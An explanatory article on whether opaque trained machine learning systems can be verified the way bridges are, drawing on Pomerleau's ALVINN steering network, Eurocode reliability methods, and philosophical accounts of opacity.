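# Opacity of trained machine learning systems and whether their reliability can be verified like that of engineered structures

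## How trained systems are made and what it means to verify one

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs from examples. A developer collects examples of a task done correctly, and an automatic procedure adjusts numbers inside the program until its outputs fit those examples. The resulting trained systems translate text, read medical scans, steer cars and write software. Most today are neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. Nobody writes the rules a trained system works by, and even experts who examine one often cannot say why it gives the output it does. This is called opacity, and it comes in several kinds. It matters most where a wrong output can hurt someone, because engineers in those fields expect to check a design before anyone depends on it.

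### Pomerleau's highway test

In an early, well-documented case, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built a system that steered a vehicle from camera images. He called it ALVINN, for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network. A person drove for a few minutes while the computer took in the camera images and the driver's steering, and then the system took over the steering. Pomerleau's doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), describes training it on two miles of a four-lane divided highway and letting it drive on from there. After about four miles, it reached a bridge with concrete barriers along the edge and swerved sharply, and the safety driver had to step in.

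In 2016 Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* retold the story as taking place in 1991, in a Humvee on city streets. The date fits a thesis submitted in February 1992, and Time magazine also described ALVINN driving a Humvee. The city streets seem to be a mistake, since the bridge in the thesis is on the highway.

Nothing in the vehicle had broken. To find the cause, Pomerleau drew the numbers inside the network as pictures, one for each of its four internal units. Light squares showed where a bright pixel raised the unit's value, and dark squares showed where it lowered the value. Some of the strongest squares were in the upper corners of the image, well away from the lane markings. The training images had a patch of grass in the upper left, which grew larger as the vehicle drifted left and needed to turn right. The system had therefore steered largely by the grass, and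 on the bridge a barrier stood where the grass had been. Pomerleau checked this explanation on 180 test images, 32 of which showed a guardrail. The average steering error on those 32 was more than double the average for the whole set.

His first repair made the problem worse. He added random speckle to the training images, a standard way to discourage reliance on accidental detail, but the speckle hid the thin lane markings and left the large patch of grass easy to see. Disturbing whole objects worked. In three out of four presentations, the software recoloured a region of the image or added a false one, mostly towards the upper corners. After training on these images, the weights from the corners were small, and the vehicle crossed the bridge where it had previously failed. It went on to drive 21.2 miles, then a world record for autonomous driving. That run ended when the road changed width,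 a problem the repair did not address.

### From a formula to a network

A neural network is a mathematical function assembled from many small ones. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, a textbook, starts with about the smallest there is:

f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1)

The network doubles its input, adds one, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. An input of 3 gives 7, and an input of −2 gives 0. The 2 and the 1 are the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour and that training can change. Parameters that multiply an input are also called weights. Without this cutoff at zero or another nonlinear step, any series of these multiplications and additions would reduce to a single straight-line formula. With such a step, a large enough network can approximate any continuous function.

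ALVINN had the same ingredients in greater number. Its input was a camera image shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels, or 960 brightness values. Each of four internal, or "hidden", units took a weighted sum of all 960 values and passed it through a bend. Each of 30 output units then did the same with the four results. The outputs stood for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, and the vehicle steered towards the peak of activity among them. Waibel, in the lecture slides *ALVINN*, counts 3,994 weights (961 × 4 + 5 × 30). The extra input in each layer is a constant that serves as the "+ 1" in the formula above.

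Training uses a loss, a single number that grows as the network's outputs move away from the right answers. A common choice is the square of the difference between the two. If the right answer for the input 1 is 5, the small network above gives 3, so the loss is (3 − 5)² = 4. By calculus, raising either parameter lowers the loss at a rate of 4 per unit. Training therefore raises each parameter by a small amount, say a hundredth of that rate, so that 2 becomes 2.04 and 1 becomes 1.04. The output is now 3.08 and the loss about 3.69. Repeating such steps over many examples brings the parameters to values at which the average loss is low.

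Pomerleau used backpropagation, a procedure that calculates the adjustment to every weight in a layered network at once. His computer kept 200 images in memory, replaced some of them with new ones every 2.5 seconds, and adjusted the weights each time. About 100 rounds, or about four minutes of driving, were enough to train the network. The correct answers came from the driver's steering. For a language model, they come from the text itself, since the task is to predict the next word from the words before it.

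The loss also explains why the network relied on grass to steer. Training lowers the loss using any cue that helps, and over many miles of highway the grass was a good guide to steering. Pomerleau doubted that longer training drives would have fixed the problem. Bridges are so rare that a network could steer badly on the few bridge images, steer slightly better on all the others, and still end with a lower total loss. Researchers now call a cue like the grass a shortcut.

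A low loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a network will do well on new ones. Developers therefore keep some examples, the held-out test set, out of training and measure the network's errors on them afterwards. In *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, Pomerleau describes a fault that such a test caught. To show the network what the road looks like from off-centre, he shifted and rotated each camera image in software. The shift left a blank strip at the edge of the image, and his first method of filling the strip smeared the painted lines sideways. The length of the smear happened to correlate with the correct steering direction, so the network learned to rely on it. On 100 real images held out of training, which had no smears, that network's steering differed from the driver's by 3.5 output units on average, compared with 2.2 for a network trained with a better filling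 method.

A test set can reveal a failure only if it includes the conditions that cause it. Pomerleau trained another network on a dirt road with a ditch on the right. It drove well in that direction but lurched from edge to edge on the way back, when the ditch was on the left. Testing it on held-out images from the outward trip would probably not have revealed the problem.

### Written rules and learned ones

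The alternative in Pomerleau's day was to write the steering rule by hand. A programmer decided which features of the image mattered, wrote detectors for them, and wrote a formula to convert their positions into a steering direction. The company Martin Marietta built a system of this kind. It subtracted the red part of the camera image from the blue, marked every pixel above a threshold as road, and steered for the middle of the largest marked region. It reached 20 kilometres an hour on straight, clear stretches of single-lane road. Anyone who reads the rule can see that it depends on the road being bluer than its surroundings, and can predict without a road test that it would fail on a dirt road, for example, because dirt is strong in red and weak in blue.

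ALVINN's counterpart to that rule is a list of 3,994 numbers, none of them labelled "grass". Pomerleau traced the dependence on grass using pictures of the weights and his knowledge of the training road. ALVINN still drove better than the hand-written systems. With a few minutes' training for each, its networks handled dirt tracks, a bicycle path, suburban streets and highways. On the same computers, they drove four to six times as fast as the hand-written systems did on the roads those systems had been written for. The written rule kept one practical advantage, since a programmer could adapt it to a wider road by changing where the program looked, whereas ALVINN needed a new network.

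ALVINN was also small enough to examine whole. Pomerleau's thesis made it a central claim that neural networks "are not just black boxes", and he supported much of that claim for networks with four hidden units. But one of his pictures showed a column of strong weights at the far right that he called "puzzling" and could not fit into his explanation.

Current systems are far larger. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 700 million times as many as ALVINN had. Reading out one parameter a second would take a little over an hour for ALVINN and about 89,000 years for Kimi K3. Its maker calls it the largest system whose parameters anyone may download. DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, describes a model trained on 33 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which has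 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them to process any one token. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that training took about two months on 4,000 specialised processors.

### What engineers mean by verification

People who build reactors, aircraft and railway signals have established terms for describing how they check them. A household smoke alarm can illustrate these terms.

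A *specification* is an exact statement of what a thing must and must not do. A smoke alarm's specification might require the alarm to sound at 85 decibels, measured at three metres, within 30 seconds of the smoke reaching a stated density, and to stay silent below that density.

*Verification* means showing that a system meets its specification. To verify the alarm, a technician puts it in a chamber, lets in smoke, and measures how quickly and how loudly it sounds. For a computer program, verification can be a proof. Albarghouthi traces this method to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a short program for computing factorials always stops and always gives the right answer. Turing proved a small statement about each instruction and then combined them.

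*Validation* means showing that the specification is the right one for the intended use. An alarm can meet its specification in every chamber test and still fail to wake a child behind a closed door, because its makers specified the wrong requirements.

The *operating conditions* are the range and mix of inputs a system receives in use. For the alarm, these include steam, dust, cold nights, a weakening battery and, rarely, a fire. The mix matters as well as the range, because an alarm above a cooker is exposed to burnt toast far more often than one in a hallway, and repeated false alarms may lead its owner to remove the battery.

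*Reliability* is the probability that a system will meet its specification over a stated period under stated conditions. An example is "a 98 per cent chance of working throughout ten years in a dry hallway". The percentage has no definite meaning if either the period or the conditions are missing. Commercial aviation has achieved very high reliability. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) puts the fatality risk for jet aircraft in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. No system has zero risk, so safety engineers aim to reduce the risk below a level that society will tolerate. That level differs between an airliner and a military aircraft, for example.

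Safety engineers traditionally analyse the requirements and write the specification first, then design the system, then test it against the specification, because a mistake found late costs far more to fix than one found on paper. The resulting safety argument holds for environments like those the designers considered, and according to the National Academies, its success depends on someone having defined those environments.

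ALVINN is difficult to verify because its task is hard to specify exactly. "Keep to the lane" is clear enough to a driver, but an exact version would have to state which steering directions are acceptable for every possible pattern of 960 brightness values. Albarghouthi similarly points out that nobody can mathematically define the task of recognising a cat in a photograph, which is why people use deep learning (the training of many-layered networks) for it. Developers can still specify some requirements, such as that a small change to a few pixels never changes the label, or that a collision-avoidance network turns an aircraft right when another approaches from the left. Training examples also partly specify the task, but examples from two miles of road with no guardrail in view don't show what the vehicle should do beside one.

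The other terms are just as hard to apply to ALVINN. Its operating conditions included bridges, passing cars and changes in road width, and no one had listed them beforehand. Its reliability is unknown because two runs, of 4 miles and 21.2 miles, are far too few to estimate a probability. Engineers do have a category for failures in which every part works. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 covers systems that operate as intended but meet a situation beyond their capabilities, which fairly describes what happened at the bridge.

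Can evidence gathered before use establish that a trained system will meet its requirements under its operating conditions, as calculation and inspection can for a bridge? If nobody can say how the system arrives at its outputs, what kind of evidence could establish this?

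## How a bridge is verified before it opens

Engineers gather most of the evidence that a new bridge is safe before it opens. They test samples of the materials, calculate how loads will affect the structure, and compare those effects with what it can bear. In Europe the method comes from a common set of design standards, the Eurocodes. BSI's *Eurocode* (2002), the British edition of the first standard in the set, sets general rules that the other standards apply to steel, concrete, timber and other materials.

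The rules are based on limit states, which are conditions beyond which a structure no longer meets one of its requirements. Ultimate limit states concern safety, such as a girder snapping, a pier tipping over or the ground giving way. Serviceability limit states concern use, and a footbridge that shakes enough to alarm people has passed one even if nothing is about to break. An engineer identifies the limit states that matter for a structure and shows by calculation that it will not reach any of them.

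### A beam worked through

For strength, the check is one inequality:

E_d ≤ R_d

E_d is the effect of the loads, for example how hard they bend a beam. R_d is the resistance, the most the beam can take. The d stands for "design" and marks a value that the engineer has made deliberately pessimistic by multiplying or dividing by what the standards call partial factors.

Take a beam that holds up a floor and spans 6 metres between two supports. (Bridges have partial factors of their own, but the steps are the same.) The weight of the beam and the floor makes a permanent load of 10 kilonewtons (kN) on each metre, about the weight of a tonne. People and furniture add an imposed load of 15. BSI recommends factors of 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.5 for imposed loads, which are harder to predict. The design load is then

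1.35 × 10 + 1.5 × 15 = 36 kN/m

or 216 kN over the whole beam. Each support pushes up with half of that, 108 kN. The beam bends hardest in the middle. There, the push from one support acts at a distance of 3 metres, a turning effect of 324 kNm, and the load on that half of the beam, centred 1.5 metres away, takes back 162. The remaining 162 kNm is the bending moment that the beam has to resist. Without the factors it would be 112.5.

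A steelmaker pulls samples apart in a testing machine and guarantees a strength, commonly 355 newtons per square millimetre. To calculate the beam's resistance, the engineer divides this strength by a partial factor, usually 1.0 for steel in bending and 1.5 for concrete, whose strength varies more. The engineer then multiplies the result by a number that depends only on the shape of the beam's cross-section. For a standard I-beam 270 millimetres deep, the resistance is 172 kNm. This is more than 162 kNm, so the beam passes, as long as the floor stops it from buckling sideways.

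The same beam sags too much. Serviceability checks normally use factors of 1.0, so the load is 25 kN/m, which makes the middle of the beam drop by about 35 millimetres. The designer and the client agree on a limit, commonly a 250th of the span, which is 24 millimetres here. The engineer would therefore choose a deeper beam.

A whole structure needs many such checks, under many combinations of loads. Loads rarely peak together, so when floor load is the main load on a building, the engineer counts only 0.6 of the wind load. The engineer must also choose which situations to check. CEN's *Eurocode* (2020), a draft of the standard's second edition by the European standards body, lists everyday use, temporary states such as construction and repair, accidents such as fire or impact, earthquakes, and fatigue from repeated loading. The chosen situations must cover "all conditions that can reasonably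 be foreseen". The revised standard still relies mainly on partial factors, according to UNI's *Scope of FprEN 1990*, a summary from the Italian standards body.

Inspectors then check that the builders followed the design. Sometimes engineers also test the finished structure by putting a heavy load on it. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, calls such a proof load the "ultimate test", but advises engineers to consider carefully what it leaves uncertain. A beam that holds ten tonnes at its middle will also hold five there, but a program may handle one input correctly and fail on the next.

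### The reliability index

Partial factors produce a pass or a fail. To express how likely a structure is to fail, engineers use the reliability index, written β. JCSS's *Reliability*, part of a model code from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety, defines it as

β = −Φ⁻¹(P_f)

Here P_f is the probability of failure over a stated period. Φ gives the share of a normal distribution (a bell curve) that lies below a point measured in standard deviations from the mean, and Φ⁻¹ gives the point for a known share. An index of 2.3 means a 1 in 100 chance of failure, 3.1 means 1 in 1,000, and 4.3 means 1 in 100,000.

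Suppose a stronger beam has a mean resistance of 250 kNm with a standard deviation of 20 kNm. The largest bending moment on it in 50 years has a mean of 130 kNm and a standard deviation of 24 kNm. The two quantities are independent and normally distributed. The beam fails if the margin R − E, its resistance minus the load effect, falls below zero. The margin has a mean of 250 − 130 = 120 kNm and a standard deviation of √(20² + 24²), or about 31.24 kNm. β is the number of standard deviations between zero and the mean margin, here 120 / 31.24 ≈ 3.84, which corresponds to a P_f of about 6 in 100,000.

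The Eurocode target for ordinary buildings such as homes and offices is 3.8 over 50 years, a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000, so this beam just meets it. The target is 4.3 for grandstands and concert halls, where a collapse could kill many people, and 3.3, or about 1 in 2,000, for greenhouses and barns. A target of 3.8 over 50 years is equivalent to 4.7 over one year if each year's worst load is independent of the others.

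The same calculation can also give partial factors. Among the combinations of load effect and resistance at which this beam would just fail, the most likely has both at about 201 kNm, which is 1.54 times the mean load effect. Engineers describe a material by a cautious "characteristic" strength that 95 per cent of samples exceed. Here that is 217 kNm, or 1.08 times 201 kNm. A designer who multiplied the mean load effect by 1.54 and divided the characteristic strength by 1.08 would arrive at this beam without calculating any probabilities. Vrouwenvelder describes how code writers can calculate such factors for a range of typical structures and average the results.

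### Why engineers call the probability notional

BSI describes such probabilities as "only notional values". They need not match structures' actual failure rate, and committees use them to help set factors and compare designs.

One reason, as the worked example shows, is that the answer depends on the far tails of two curves, where data are scarce. Suppose the beam, the means and the standard deviations stay the same, but the load follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer upper tail and which CEN's draft uses for the extremes of varying loads. The calculated probability of failure then rises from 6 in 100,000 to about 1.6 in 1,000, and β drops from 3.8 to 2.9. BSI acknowledges that the calculations behind the 2002 standard mostly used bell curves for varying loads for simplicity, although extreme-value distributions would have suited those loads better.

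Designs that satisfy the code also differ widely in reliability. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, calculated β for structural members designed with the factors that different European countries had chosen. The values ranged from 2.9 for a composite floor slab in Latvia to 6.8 for a masonry wall in the United Kingdom. Taken literally, these are failure probabilities of about 2 in 1,000 and 5 in a trillion, and the second is too small for anyone to check by observation.

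Reliability targets also differ between documents. For the most common design situation, JCSS's *Target Reliability* proposes a one-year index of 4.2, which corresponds to a failure probability P_f roughly ten times as high as the Eurocode's 4.7 does. JCSS lowers the target where extra safety is expensive. Vrouwenvelder remarks that the Eurocode value does not account for this cost, although in theory it should. Vrouwenvelder also argues that the data are too sparse to treat P_f as a frequency, and that it is a degree of belief, which an engineer should revise when an inspection finds a crack.

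According to BSI, the Eurocode committees set most of the partial factors from "long experience of building tradition" rather than from probabilities. They chose values that led to structures like those already standing.

Proske (2023), in *Development of Safety in Structural Standards*, compared calculated failure probabilities with recorded collapses for eight kinds of structure. For bridges, the median calculated probability was 2.0 in 10,000 and the median observed frequency was 1.2 in 10,000. For buildings, with single earthquakes left out, the figures were about 11 and 3 in a million. The calculated figure was typically about twice the observed one, and only nuclear power plants failed more often than calculated, by a small margin. Proske attributes the difference to cautious assumptions and quality control. These medians cover very mixed collections, so they are weak evidence for the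 figure calculated for any one bridge. The observed frequency for bridges is also about 90 times what the design target, a one-year reliability index of 4.7, would imply. This comparison is rough because the target applies to a single member of a new design, while the record includes old bridges and many that floods destroyed.

### What brings bridges down

Proske estimates that the collapse frequency of bridges falls by a factor of nearly five each century. He also cites figures from *Causes and Consequences of Metallic Bridge Failures* (Imam and Chryssanthopoulos, 2012) on why bridges collapse. Lack of knowledge caused more than half of the collapses before 1900 and causes almost none today, while the share due to natural hazards rose from 5 to 30 per cent. The title limits the study to metal bridges, but other records also show that floods and the erosion they cause are the main reason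 bridges fall. The floods of July 2021 destroyed at least 62 bridges in Germany.

A bridge can fail even if the engineer's calculations were correct, because a flood can be larger than the one it was designed for. After floods on the Elbe in 2002, 2006, 2011 and 2013, experts proposed raising the river's design flow from 4,000 to 4,545 cubic metres a second. Earthquake rules have changed even more. Proske reports that only about 15 per cent of Switzerland's 2.5 million structures have an adequate earthquake design by current standards. The loads that engineers consider foreseeable have grown, so the builders of the other structures did not necessarily make mistakes.

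New kinds of bridge have brought back failures caused by lack of knowledge. The railway bridge over the Dee at Chester, which had long cast-iron girders strengthened with wrought-iron bars, collapsed under a train in 1847. Penn State's *Dee Bridge Collapse* describes foundry tests that used only stationary loads and left out the weight of the oak beams and stone ballast. Painters working under the bridge had measured the girders sagging by 3 to 5 inches as trains passed, but its engineer, Robert Stephenson, apparently did not know how far they moved. French builders put up more than 200 cable bridges within a few years of 1830, before the Basse-Chaîne bridge collapsed in 1850 and killed over 200 people. Several steel box-girder bridges collapsed around 1970. Proske sees a cycle in which confidence in a new type of bridge grows until a disaster ends it.

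The best-known case is the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, which opened in July 1940 and fell that November in a wind of about 65 kilometres an hour. Its designers had treated wind as a steady sideways push, and the bridge could resist a far harder push than that day's wind. But the deck was narrow and shallow and twisted easily. As it twisted, it changed the flow of air around it, which twisted it further. A larger partial factor on the sideways push would not have accounted for this, because the calculation had no term for twisting. Designers of long bridges have since tested models in wind tunnels.

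London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, closed two days after it opened in June 2000. It swayed sideways by several centimetres when crowds crossed, though it was never close to collapse. Its engineers had checked for the up-and-down force of footsteps, as the codes of the time led them to do, but people also push slightly sideways with each step. Once the deck began to move, walkers adjusted their steps to keep their balance, and so pushed in time with it. Tests showed that the sway stayed small up to a certain number of walkers and then grew quickly. The bridge reopened in 2002 with about 90 dampers, and CEN's draft now has an annex on vibration from pedestrians.

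Neither effect was wholly new. Wind had shaken several suspension bridges to pieces in the nineteenth century, and Japanese researchers had described in 1993 how crowds made a footbridge sway. A calculation covers only the hazards that engineers include in it. Both cases fit Vrouwenvelder's view that completely unknown hazards are very rare, and that engineers more often forget, neglect or underestimate hazards that somebody already knows about.

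### Errors that the factors leave out

The calculation also assumes that people do their work properly. CEN's draft states that it makes no allowance for gross human errors, such as a misread drawing or missing reinforcement. JCSS limits its targets to structures "as designed (not as built)". Yet a review by Ren, Terwel and van Gelder (2023), *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety*, reports that many studies attribute 60 to 90 per cent of structural failures to human error. The reviewers are somewhat suspicious of that range, because investigators in construction often stop once they find someone to blame and do not ask about the budget, the schedule or the missing second check.

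The de la Concorde overpass near Montreal collapsed in 2006, killing five people. UNC Charlotte's *Bridge Failure Cases* lists its faults as poor concrete, thick slabs without steel to resist shear, missing waterproofing and possible damage during repairs in 1992. Drivers had noticed bumps at the joints, and chunks of concrete fell shortly before the collapse.

Beck, Rodrigues da Silva and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the dependency between optimal redundancy and optimal inspection of structural systems* that well-built, well-kept structures typically fail because of abnormal loads, unexpected ways of breaking, or gross errors that the checks missed, rather than because an unusually high load meets an unusually weak member. β measures the chance of that last coincidence. If they are right, a satisfactory β shows that one cause of failure is rare, and engineers need other evidence about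 the rest.

Part of that evidence comes from how people organise the work. BSI's guidance lets designers check their own calculations for minor structures. A colleague checks the calculations for ordinary structures, and a separate organisation checks them for the most critical ones. Engineers also try to make structures robust, so that losing one part for any reason does not bring down the whole. Beck and colleagues modelled several bars that share a load and may suffer hidden damage. The cheapest design needed more inspections when damage was more frequent.

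### Margins against what nobody can calculate

People built bridges that lasted long before any of these methods existed. Proske puts the age of bridge building at about 6,000 years, and the Pons Fabricius in Rome, from 62 BC, still carries pedestrians. The FESI Bulletin (2018) dates the first proposal for a statistical basis for safety factors to the 1940s. Roman builders had no theory that could predict the stress in an arch, and they copied proportions that had worked. Copying works for stone arches because the stone is usually far stronger than it needs to be, so whether the arch stands depends on its shape.

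The surviving bridges are a real objection to the idea that only a theory can make a structure trustworthy, even though they are a biased sample that leaves out those that fell. Builders could rely on experience as long as they repeated the same forms under similar loads, but it was a poor guide to cast-iron railway girders. The Eurocode's factors incorporate some of that experience into modern calculations.

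A safety factor is a similar margin. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, a 1961 paper, proposed replacing it with the probability of failure, as the only rational measure of safety. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, disagree. They find probabilities useful for deciding which dangers to tackle first and for comparing safety measures. But they argue that in most applications the uncertainties are too large to calculate an objective probability of failure, and that some dangers have no meaningful probability at all. For those dangers, they consider safety factors indispensable. An engineer who makes a beam 50% stronger protects it against a heavier crowd than expected, a bad batch of steel, or an arithmetic error, without having to estimate the chance of any of them.

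Tacoma Narrows shows that extra strength protects a bridge only against dangers that strength can resist. Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, identify a similar assumption in toxicology. Toxicologists set a safe dose for people by dividing a dose that did not harm animals, often by 10 because humans may be more sensitive than the animals and by another 10 because some humans are more sensitive than others. The rule makes sense only if a smaller dose is never more dangerous than a larger one. A margin works only if engineers or toxicologists can change some quantity, such as strength or dose, in a direction known to be safer.

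### The four conditions

Verifying a structure by calculation before use therefore needs four things:

1. **A specification.** The beam has to resist 162 kNm and sag by no more than 24 millimetres. Without such figures, there would be nothing to compare its strength and stiffness with.
2. **Known operating conditions.** The engineer has to know roughly what people, wind, water and traffic will do. The Elbe floods and the crowds on the Millennium Bridge were gaps in this knowledge.
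3. **A theory that predicts the whole from measured parts.** A pulled sample of steel and the shape of a cross-section are enough to predict when a beam will fail. At Tacoma Narrows, the theory left out how the deck and the wind would act on each other.
4. **Margins, so that small errors have small effects.** If the steel is 5 per cent weaker than its maker guaranteed, the beam's resistance falls by 5 per cent, from 172 to 163 kNm, and it still passes.

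Critics say that trained systems lack all four. ALVINN, Pomerleau's steering network, had no exact specification and no list of the conditions it would meet. No theory could predict from its weights how it would steer beside a concrete barrier. It also had no safety margin, since a change in the corner of the image was enough to make it swerve. The computer scientist Eerke Boiten has made a related argument from software engineering. If the critics are right on all four counts, nobody can verify a trained system the way engineers verify a bridge.

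The argument has two weak points. First, a trained system might partly meet some of the conditions, for instance if its developers can specify a few critical requirements exactly or prove that small changes to an input have small effects. Second, the conditions apply to only one method of establishing reliability. Roman builders did not meet the third condition, but people had good reason to trust their arches after enough of them had stood for long enough under loads that changed little.

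## What opacity is and where it comes from

Pomerleau could read every one of ALVINN's weights exactly, but he did not foresee from them that the vehicle would swerve at a bridge. People call this difficulty of predicting a system's behavior from its weights "opacity", and they use the same word for several other problems that need different remedies.

In 2016 the social scientist Jenna Burrell drew an influential distinction between three kinds of opacity: a company may keep its program secret, a reader may lack the technical skill to follow it, or a skilled reader with full access may still be unable to say why it gives a particular output. The third kind arises because learning adjusts a great many numbers at once to reduce an error, while people reason with a few meaningful ideas at a time. Even Pomerleau, who built ALVINN, found one column of its weights puzzling. Publishing a program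 ends the secrecy, and training in programming makes up for a lack of skill, but neither removes the opacity that comes from learning.

### Opaque to whom?

The most cited definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that matter for judging the result. The opacity is *essential* if the limits of human minds prevent the person from ever knowing them all.

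Under this definition, a system can stop being opaque. When the vehicle swerved, Pomerleau did not know that ALVINN relied on grass, but he learned this once he had drawn its weights as pictures. Humphreys discusses equations that only a computer can solve, step by step. The opacity of those computations would disappear if mathematicians found an exact formula for the solution.

No person could follow every step of a current language model, which uses billions of parameters to process each token. This opacity depends on human limits as well as on the model. Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* takes "essential" opacity to mean that people have no realistic way around those limits, and adds that Humphreys allowed for forms of science that AI systems could follow but people could not.

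Crooked Timber (2026), a blog written by academics, describes the same problem in terms of time, since neither users nor engineers can follow the steps behind a language model's output as it appears. But speed can't be the main source of the opacity. Creel points out in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to watch, and that a programmer can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs.

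Beisbart (2021) points out in *Opacity thought through* that Humphreys's definition does not settle what counts as a relevant element. If the elements are large, such as the state of a simulated climate at a given date, a scientist can know them all and the simulation is not opaque. If they are as small as single additions, probably nobody needs to know each of them. Durán and Formanek proposed revising the definition so that a calculation is opaque when nobody can check it by hand.

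Beisbart considers that too narrow as well, and imagines a super-scientist called Susan who has checked every computation in a simulation. Susan knows that a variable rose above 1 at a certain step, but she may not grasp that it did so because it had passed 0.8 one step earlier while two other variables were above 0.1. She also may not be able to say what would have happened if one of those values had been different. Conway's Game of Life is a real example. Cells on a grid switch on and off by a few rules that are easy to learn, but it is very hard to understand how the resulting patterns arise.

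Beisbart therefore defines opacity by its effect. A method is opaque to the extent that scientists of average ability find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Understanding an outcome includes being able to work out how changes would affect it. For example, the British climate model HadCM3 predicted that the sea would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. A scientist who understood that result could say roughly how it would change if the model treated clouds differently, or what would have to be different for the rise to be 0.32 metres.

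The scientist can change the clouds and run the model again. Beisbart accepts that this helps, but it is slow and usually shows the direction of an effect rather than its size. A low-resolution version of HadCM3 took about four hours on one processor to simulate a month. At that rate, the 110 years of the sea-level prediction would take about 220 days, whereas the same kind of question about the beam in the floor can be answered with one line of arithmetic.

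### The algorithm, the code and the run

Creel sets secrecy and lack of skill aside and asks what a skilled person with full access might still not know. The answer can lie at any of three levels:

- **Functional transparency** is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rule by which the system turns inputs into outputs.
- **Structural transparency** is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
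- **Run transparency** is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data.

A person can have any one of these without the others. For instance, cosmic rays sometimes flip bits in the electronics of telescopes carried by balloons. Someone who understood the algorithm and the code perfectly would not find that fault, because it occurs only in a particular run.

Climate models often lack functional transparency even though people wrote all of their code. A climate model combines separate models of parts such as the air, oceans, ice and vegetation. When these don't work together, programmers add local fixes, called kludges, that have no basis in theory and serve only to make the model run. Over the years the kludges accumulate, and the program may no longer follow the algorithm described in its documentation. Software written by hand can therefore be opaque, as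 machine learning systems can. A bridge calculation full of unexplained correction terms would be opaque too, and an engineer checking it would presumably reject it.

A neural network can be opaque even when its makers publish every weight. Given the weights and an input image, a person can trace each unit's response through a small network to the final label, but still not know why the network labels images correctly, how much each unit contributed, or why another network trained for the same task makes different mistakes. Textbooks describe the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, but no one has written down the rule that the trained weights carry out. Moonshot made Kimi K3's parameters public by releasing the model for anyone to download, but the release did not reveal what rule those parameters carry out.

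Creel illustrates the stakes with the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Its detectors register 600 million collisions a second, and software discards all but about 100 of them. Physicists have considered using neural networks for this sorting, but some called the prospect "a nightmare" because nobody could reconstruct why the software had kept one collision and discarded another.

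### Which property makes a model opaque

Researchers have blamed opacity on each of five properties of neural networks: their large size, their use of continuous quantities, their nonlinear steps, their internal units with no assigned meaning, and their training on small batches of examples in random order. Søgaard's *On the opacity of deep neural networks* separates two questions that the word "opacity" had covered, then tests these properties one at a time.

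A model is *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it cannot in general explain why it gives a particular output for a particular input. It is *training-opaque* if they cannot explain how the training data produced its parameters. A doctor can likewise explain a diagnosis by pointing to the case at hand ("this patch on the scan looks like a tumour") or to past cases ("your symptoms match those of earlier patients who had cancer").

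To test whether a property makes networks opaque, Søgaard adds it to a model that everyone considers transparent and asks whether the model becomes opaque. Removing the property from a network would be a poor test, since another property might keep the network opaque even if the removed one also causes opacity.

Two kinds of model serve as the starting point. A small decision tree is a flowchart of questions. A naive Bayes classifier weighs each feature of the input separately, using proportions counted from the training data. If 40 out of 100 spam messages contain the word "free", the classifier's number for that word in spam is 0.4. The test gives these results:

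| Property added | Causes inference-opacity? | Causes training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | No |
| Continuous quantities | No | No |
| Nonlinear steps | No | No |
| Parameters without fixed meaning | No | No |
| Training in small ordered batches | No | Yes, unless the order provably makes no difference |

Continuous quantities are the easiest to rule out as a sufficient cause of opacity, because a small naive Bayes classifier uses them and people can follow it. Nonlinear steps are familiar from income tax, where the rate changes at a threshold. In Søgaard's two-step example, the first step changes x to 3x + 4 if x is above 30 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If the result is above 15, the second step multiplies it by 4 and adds 3. An input of 10 stays at 10, an input of 20 becomes 83, and an input of 40 becomes 499. This takes some care to follow, but no more than a small decision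 tree does. Parameters without a fixed meaning are not enough to cause opacity either, since science uses many convenient compound quantities, such as mass, which is volume times density.

Size makes outputs hard to explain. A classifier might call a 50-word film review positive because it has four favourable words and two unfavourable ones. For a very long review, the explanation would be that thousands of small weights on one side outweighed thousands on the other, which is too much for anyone to keep in mind. Each weight is still easy to account for, however, because it is a proportion that anyone can check by counting again. A huge naive Bayes classifier is therefore inference-opaque but not training-opaque.

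Training in batches has the reverse effect, as a model with a single parameter can illustrate. Suppose the parameter starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each right answer in turn. If the answers are 2 and then 4, it moves to 1 and then to 2.5. If the order is reversed, it moves to 2 and stays there. A model that took the average would end at 3 in either case. Someone who sees only the final 2.5 and the two examples cannot explain the number without knowing the order, but the model itself is still simple to use and understand. Søgaard exempts procedures that learn from one example at a time but are guaranteed to give the same result in any order.

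In real networks, the starting values matter too. How much an example changes a network depends on the errors the network is making at that moment, so two networks with different random starting values will learn from different examples even if they see the same data in the same order. A complete record of training would help in principle, but it would be far larger than the network. Even ALVINN's short training involved some 400,000 adjustments.

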